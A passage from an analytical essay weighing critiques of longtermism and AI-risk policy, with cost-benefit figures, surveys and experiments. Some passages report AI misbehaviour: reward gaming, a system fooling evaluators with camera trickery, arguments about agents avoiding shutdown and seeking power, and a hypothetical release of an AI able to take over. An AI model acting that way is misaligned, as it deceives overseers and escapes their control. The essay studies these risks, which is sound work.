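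Crary's point about method is harder to answer. Dafoe's work on structural risks shows that people in this field can study harms for which no single actor is to blame, but his examples are mostly competitions between firms or states, and he says little in them about how the competitors gained their power. MacAskill's weaker definition allows the kind of historical work Crary wants, but the field has done much less of it than of forecasting and strategy.

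### Who gets to decide

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights, accepts that future people matter. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects that a focus on long-term risk lets governments avoid politics. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a policy against it looks neutral. A government that concentrates on preventing extinction can skip questions that divide citizens, such as who should build AI and under what constraints. And if officials assume that AGI is coming, they plan around it, although voters might want to decide whether to build it.

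Loi and colleagues also distrust longtermist expected-value calculations. They point out that the probabilities are opinions, and that multiplying them by an almost infinite number of future people makes any violation of present rights look small. In their view, dignity is not a quantity that a large enough benefit can outweigh. They also make the empirical claim that concern about speculative disasters draws money and attention away from present harms.

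These critics are criticising a stronger view than MacAskill's. They define longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, but someone who regards the far future as one key priority among several need not let it override anybody's rights. They also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, causing cooperation to fail and leaving societies unable to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, which may well be true but is also a subjective estimate of probability. Dafoe had included much the same route among his risk factors.

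As evidence of political influence, Loi and colleagues mention a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that a private funder had access to an important office, but it does not show what effect the fellow had there.

Effective altruists are also demographically and politically unusual. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, cites a 2024 survey of the movement that found it was 68.8% male, 75% white and 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. The survey covers effective altruists in general, many of whom are not involved in AI governance. A group like this may not notice which harms it has overlooked, and the people affected had no part in choosing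 it, although think tanks aren't expected to be representative and their proposals still have to pass a legislature.

People other than longtermists also describe AI's future as more or less fixed. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen and DAIR, Gebru's institute. It examines what future each manifesto describes, whose values it favours, how it portrays technology and how much it leaves to human choice. In each manifesto, only the writers' own remedy can change the outcome. MIRI warns that superhuman AI will probably wipe out humanity unless governments jointly create an "off switch". Andreessen expects prosperity if regulators stay out of the way, and DAIR expects deeper injustice unless communities take power from elites.

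One text per camp is a small sample, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. "Determinism" also seems a slightly odd word for a warning that begins with "unless", since anyone who gives it must think that action could work. Still, all three groups accept very few remedies. Oldenburg and Papyshev prefer rules that officials keep adjusting as they see how AI performs in practice, and they criticise the EU's AI Act for relying on risk categories set in advance.

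Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, and he knows the complaint that talk of AGI as inevitable keeps citizens from imagining alternatives. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he replied that people who want to shape history should not work from "a naive model of what's possible". They need to know where their efforts will have lasting effects and where the system will counteract them. He argued that any group can decline a new technology, but if a rival gains wealth or military power from it, the group will eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to the rival.

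Dafoe's main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns, and Japan went without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government determined to learn everything it could about Western industry.

Japan could not refuse guns forever, but an AI law that lasted two centuries, as Japan's refusal did, would be a remarkable success. Japan had the sea to protect it, though, and a country in an AI race might get much less time. Competition also limits some choices far more than others. A country that bans large training runs on its own may fall behind, but it gives up very little by letting people appeal against automated benefits decisions. Much of AlgorithmWatch's work, such as its work on discrimination and election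 misinformation, concerns choices that competition does not limit much. Dafoe is now a director at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if people thought the race was unstoppable. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not refute it.

### Humans or happy machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI could become capable of causing human extinction in the near future. He also thinks some of the people working to make AI safe are themselves a threat. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of well-being, regardless of which species enjoys it.

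If AIs can be happy, and can get more happiness than humans from the same electricity, a total utilitarian should want them to have the electricity. Suppose a future full of blissful AIs would contain a thousand times as much well-being as one that humans control. A strict total utilitarian would then give up the human future for a greater than one-in-a-thousand chance of the AI future, even if humans would die out whether or not the gamble succeeded.

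Hendrycks allows that none of the people he has in mind may endorse extinction, but he worries about decisions that trade some human safety for a chance at greater total wellbeing. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control of all aspects of society, utilitarians at an AI company might see this as locking in worse values and be tempted to release an AI that could take over. He notes that Bostrom and Carl Shulman have described a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. Bostrom's institute also sometimes used "hx-risk" for threats to humans specifically, while "x-risk" meant threats to all intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under that definition of x-risk, a universe of happy machines without any people would hardly count as an existential catastrophe.

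The evidence that anyone would act this way is thin. Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is one person's estimate. He also lists personal and professional ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, but such ties do not make someone a total utilitarian. He gives no example of an employee who put the welfare of AIs ahead of human survival.

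Effective altruists discussed the essay in a Forum thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter said the movement seems almost obsessed with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian might doubt that AIs can feel anything, or fear that they would suffer. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, as slave owners would have. That comparison shows only that an unwelcome conclusion can be correct.

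Hendrycks would replace impartiality with eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to. Another commenter asked whether this would justify sexism or nationalism, and said that a table in the eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether you could really matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. These are serious problems for eigenism, but they do not make total utilitarianism any more acceptable.

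Another reply in the thread was that even someone who wanted AI successors should want researchers to solve alignment first, because a misaligned system would pursue arbitrary goals rather than well-being. That gives utilitarians and everybody else a common interest in safety research for now, but it does not settle how long to wait. *The standard case for delaying AI* partly supports Hendrycks by arguing that the usual case for delay depends on moral assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. A utilitarian could still favour delay if they believed that AIs will lack morally relevant consciousness, or that misaligned ones will cause immense suffering.

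In a discussion titled *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, a Forum commenter concedes that views common among effective altruists can, in principle, justify killing people and replacing them with happier ones. The commenter cannot think of a realistic case, but sees a similar problem in decisions about advanced AI. Pressing ahead imposes some risk of sudden death on the public, while delaying risks the loss of a huge future population. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and total utilitarians may accept far more than the public would.

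Longtermism does not imply any of this. Longtermists can disagree about who should live in the far future and whether well-being can be added up. Torres, a critic of the view, says in the Truthdig conversation that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. Someone who wants humans to run their own affairs in ten thousand years can be a longtermist by MacAskill's definition and agree with Hendrycks about AI successors. But existential risk is supposed to include the loss of "humanity's prospects", so longtermists who advise governments should say whether they think machines could fulfil those prospects without us.

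Hendrycks wants much more than such a statement. He suggests that once AI can do most AI research, it may make sense for the US government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. Officials would then have to judge employees by their moral philosophy, and would gain some of the power over AI that Dafoe worried about.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

US defence officials have attacked effective altruism by name. Forlini reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm" the military into submission. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has called its ideology "dangerous".

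These remarks reflect a reasonable argument that AI companies should not dictate how the military uses a technology it may need. The president, who commands the military, is elected, unlike the moral philosophers whose followers work at those companies. The administration also fears that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the US stock market.

A supplier that sets conditions on military use has power no voter gave it, but Congress, which voters also elect, could set the conditions instead. The administration's efforts to prevent AI regulation make its appeal to democracy less convincing. Longtermists also disagree about whether America should slow down. In the "partisan" view on Maas's map, the best plan is to help a chosen champion build transformative AI first.

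Forlini sees the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into law. The movement is an easy target because its members are mostly young, highly educated and left-leaning. Some people worry that the campaign will damage the emerging common ground on AI rules. The officials' statements alone cannot establish their motives. But the slogan, like some uses of "TESCREAL", dismisses a claim by naming the people who believe it. It does not address the anxiety about AI, which many people outside the movement share, according to polls.

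### Critics who want different things

These objections lead to different positions on the law that would make companies report large training runs. Officials who think regulation helps China would presumably oppose it. Hendrycks would probably support it, but would not want utilitarians to decide what to do about the reports. AlgorithmWatch would want assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, and a say for the communities affected. Crary would point out that the law does not address private money in journalism, politics and education. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would make the law largely unnecessary.

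Longtermists therefore cannot satisfy all of these critics by satisfying one. A promise to put humans ahead of any AI successors might reassure Hendrycks, but AlgorithmWatch would still object that longtermists are unelected. If they let a citizens' assembly rank the harms, the assembly might ask for limits on military AI, which the Pentagon would also oppose. Even critics who seem to agree may have opposite aims. Hendrycks and the defence officials would both like effective altruists to have less influence over AI companies, but he wants to protect humanity from AI, while the officials want to build it faster.

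## Three factual disputes and the evidence on them

Some of the critics' objections depend on checkable facts. For example, several years of budgets would show whether AlgorithmWatch is right about where the money goes. Longtermists also make factual claims, the most basic being that there is a catastrophe to prevent.

### Does the case need longtermism?

A policy that lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, would save 34,000 American lives in expectation, since the United States has about 340 million people. US agencies value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death or the extra wages they accept for taking them. So the policy would be worth about $340 billion to Americans, not counting its value to foreigners or people not yet born.

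Shulman and Thornley work through a more careful version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count any event that kills at least 5 billion people as a global catastrophe. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which together imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

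They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. They then choose assumptions unfavorable to their case: the lowest official value of a life ($7 million), the highest official discount rate (7% a year), and benefits that arrive only at the end of the decade. The package is still worth $646 billion, with about four-fifths of that value going to Americans already alive.

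The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. Most of the money would go to pandemic defence, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether such work achieves it.

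If the calculation includes a trillion future people, the original 0.01-percentage-point reduction saves another 100 million lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives would justify spending a quadrillion dollars, several times the world's annual output. An argument that supports sensible precautions then also supports new taxes and cuts to medical care that no electorate would accept, a problem Shulman and Thornley call overshoot.

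The trillion figure is doubtful. If every century carries a one-in-ten chance of extinction, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries, long enough for roughly 130 billion births at today's rate. So a longtermist who thinks the risk is high now needs a reason to expect it to fall later.

Counting future people changes some decisions far more than others. A disaster that kills everyone is only about 1% worse for people now alive than one that kills 99% of them. But if the survivors could recover and have a trillion descendants, counting those descendants makes extinction more than a hundred times worse. A longtermist would therefore pay for refuges, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could rebuild civilisation, even though they would save very few people now alive. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction.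 The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on refuges on what voters are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

Value lock-in can happen without killing anyone, so a calculation that counts only deaths leaves out the benefit of preventing it. People now alive may hate living under the locked-in regime, but the harm to them ends when they die. If the regime removed a tenth of the value of a trillion future lives, the loss would be comparable to 100 billion deaths.

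Longtermists would also accept longer delays. Suppose advanced AI would save six million lives a year, so each year of delay loses that many. Suppose too that the first year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and each further year cuts it by half as much as the year before. If only the eight billion people now alive count, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.075 points, which it does for the first four years. If a trillion future people count too, the threshold is about 0.0006 points, and delay is worthwhile for eleven years.

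These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people could agree on a short pause and disagree about a long one. They also fit Shulman and Thornley's claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy would. The first four years of delay achieve 1.875 of the 2 points that an endless delay could.

Ordinary cost-benefit tests of the policies that longtermists actually support, such as a duty to report large training runs, would be useful evidence. If nearly all the policies passed these tests, governments would not need longtermism to justify them. If the most important ones failed, as a long moratorium might, longtermists would have to publicly defend their view of future people. Even if the policies passed, longtermism might explain why anyone proposed them. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would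 benefit from a safer world, but few have a personal interest in working for one.

### How good is the evidence of a real risk?

The calculation is worthless if there is no risk to reduce. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, a policy has to remove a thousandth of it to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk is 0.01%, the policy has to remove all of it for the same reduction.

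The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges one of the two leading arguments for the risk. The argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it and end up disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that a system could find power useful without pursuing it, and could pursue it without coming close to permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

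He accepts that AI systems often learn the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks many such examples depend on very simple systems, and none comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

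That is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about an obvious atrocity does not show how it would act during a long task without supervision. Shulman and Thornley mention a system that used camera trickery to convince human evaluators that a robot hand was completing its task. That system was simple too, but the example does concern behaviour.

Thorstad's objections to a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues are stronger. The theorem depends on counting the different values an agent could assign to outcomes. Imagine an agent that can shut down or settle permanently in one of two rooms, and suppose these three outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 to it in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids it in the other four. With more rooms, shutdown has the highest value even less often. Turner and colleagues prove a general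 version, in which keeping more options open tends to be optimal, and conjecture that such agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

But nobody trains an AI by shuffling values at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that somebody could swap those two values on paper does not mean he might easily have been a robber. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting method, most agents would choose Dreamland. Either developers have an easy way to make agents safe, or the counting method is a poor guide to what agents do. The second seems more likely, and it leaves the theorem with little value as a forecast.

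None of this shows that the risk is low. Thorstad concludes that the current level of political interest requires a correspondingly strong argument. On the cost-benefit view, a government can act on a much weaker argument, because it needs only a small chance of catastrophe and a policy that reduces that chance.

People often turn to surveys instead. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. In the previous survey, from 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

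The public seems even more worried. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Of the chatbot users polled, 85% called the tools at least somewhat helpful.

These results show that the worry extends well beyond longtermists. AI researchers also understand the technology better than most people, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an audience at Harvard whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023 to the question from which this one was adapted. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample, and the wording and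 date also differed. A public poll is weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is than of what voters might pay for, which matters in a cost-benefit analysis.

Tests of behaviour would be more informative, especially tests that a capable system cannot tell from real work and that give it a chance to disable its oversight or take resources it does not need. Thorstad's doubts would look much stronger if such systems almost never took the chance, even in unfamiliar settings, but there would be more reason to worry if they took it more often as they became more capable.

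### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Richard Seymour makes a sharp version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when AI insiders warn that their products could kill everyone, they imply that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment, and that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. He calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. His examples are Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour believes both are sincere.

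Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) likewise describes the threat as a way to misdirect opposition and regulation. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies to that editorial. Not everyone on the left agrees with Seymour. A day after his article appeared, Leigh Phillips argued in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that unions and regulators should confront the dangers together without dismissing them as hype.

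Seymour's distraction argument holds only if talk of extinction increases hype or investment, and the hype takes something away from work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction, and that more money for AI does not automatically mean less attention to its faults.

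The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

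Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the first study, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm.

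One exception came in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run. In the larger third study, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

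This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But people can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them. A legislative committee with ten days for hearings on AI has to divide them between the reporting duty and, say, discrimination in hiring. A foundation has to divide its grants, and a graduate student can write only one thesis. If the critics are right, most of the damage would occur in choices like these, which the experiments did not test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point about funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

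The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, answers that the resources spent on AI's harms need not be fixed. Suppose society spends 100 units on them, 20 on safety and 80 on ethics. If safety grows to 40 and the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 60. But if fear of extinction also raises the total to 130, ethics grows to 90. Häggström says only evidence can show which happens.

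Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023. One found that, by various measures, attention and resources for AI ethics increased substantially in the rest of the year after that spring's open letters about existential risk, though ChatGPT's popularity could explain much of the increase. The other was an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics. Häggström discloses that he works mostly on safety, and he admits that neither study is conclusive. He also found that calls for the other side to give up public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethicists.

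Experts' concerns do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to pick their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous AI capabilities (21.6%). Many of these specialists might welcome a budget that covered both kinds of harm, but their answers do not show how funding is actually divided.

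A persuasive test would compare institutions before and after they took up existential risk. Britain, which held a summit on the subject in 2023, is an obvious case. If its regulators afterwards brought fewer cases about biased or unsafe AI than regulators in similar countries, and its universities hired fewer people to study such harms, the critics would have good evidence of crowding out. If both kinds of work grew at least as fast as elsewhere, the critics should drop the charge.

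### Do money and jobs distort the field?

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. Like Hendrycks, Williams thinks the movement is too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead. A month earlier, Alexander had defended AI safety against the accusation that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or win rules that shut out smaller competitors.

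Williams alleges a conflict of interest, while Alexander is answering a charge of deliberate hype. A company that wanted to advertise its power would exaggerate the danger, but a policy researcher with friends, grants or shares in the industry would be more likely to treat it leniently, perhaps by recommending another round of safety tests when the evidence supported a halt. Alexander could therefore be entirely right about hype without answering Williams.

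Alexander has the stronger argument on deliberate hype. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, before he had a job in technology. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to disparage it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to ask him for that promise. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

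This history counts against the claim in Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the AI industry itself imposed. It does not refute the milder claim in Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such warnings can double as advertising, because a sincere warning can still impress investors.

Alexander also overstates his case when he says experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He counts Hinton as independent, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The survey he cites covers mostly academics, so it shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that insiders are equally worried. To prove deliberate hype, a critic would need evidence such as internal documents in which executives gave a much lower risk than they gave in public.

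The same history gives more reason to worry about conflicts of interest. Amodei feared AI for years and advised Karnofsky about it, but still went on to build it, and Dafoe moved from GovAI to DeepMind. Others have moved in the opposite direction. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start an alignment nonprofit, and Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned. These examples show that people move both ways, but nobody can work out from them how often it happens.

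Figures on funding are also incomplete. Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020, and Shulman and Thornley put annual spending on preventing AI catastrophes below $100 million. In a field that small, a donor such as Open Philanthropy, which helped to create it, can largely determine which organisations survive. Yet critics of the industry have also received large gifts. Thorstad mentions more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

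The most useful comparison would be between people who agree about the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could ask policy researchers the same question, along with their estimate of the risk and their financial ties to AI companies. If those with ties supported a halt much less often than others who gave the same estimate, that would be evidence for Williams's view. And if Anthropic's stock-market listing brings the movement billions of dollars, as Torres expects, observers can check whether the groups that accept the money become quieter about a halt.
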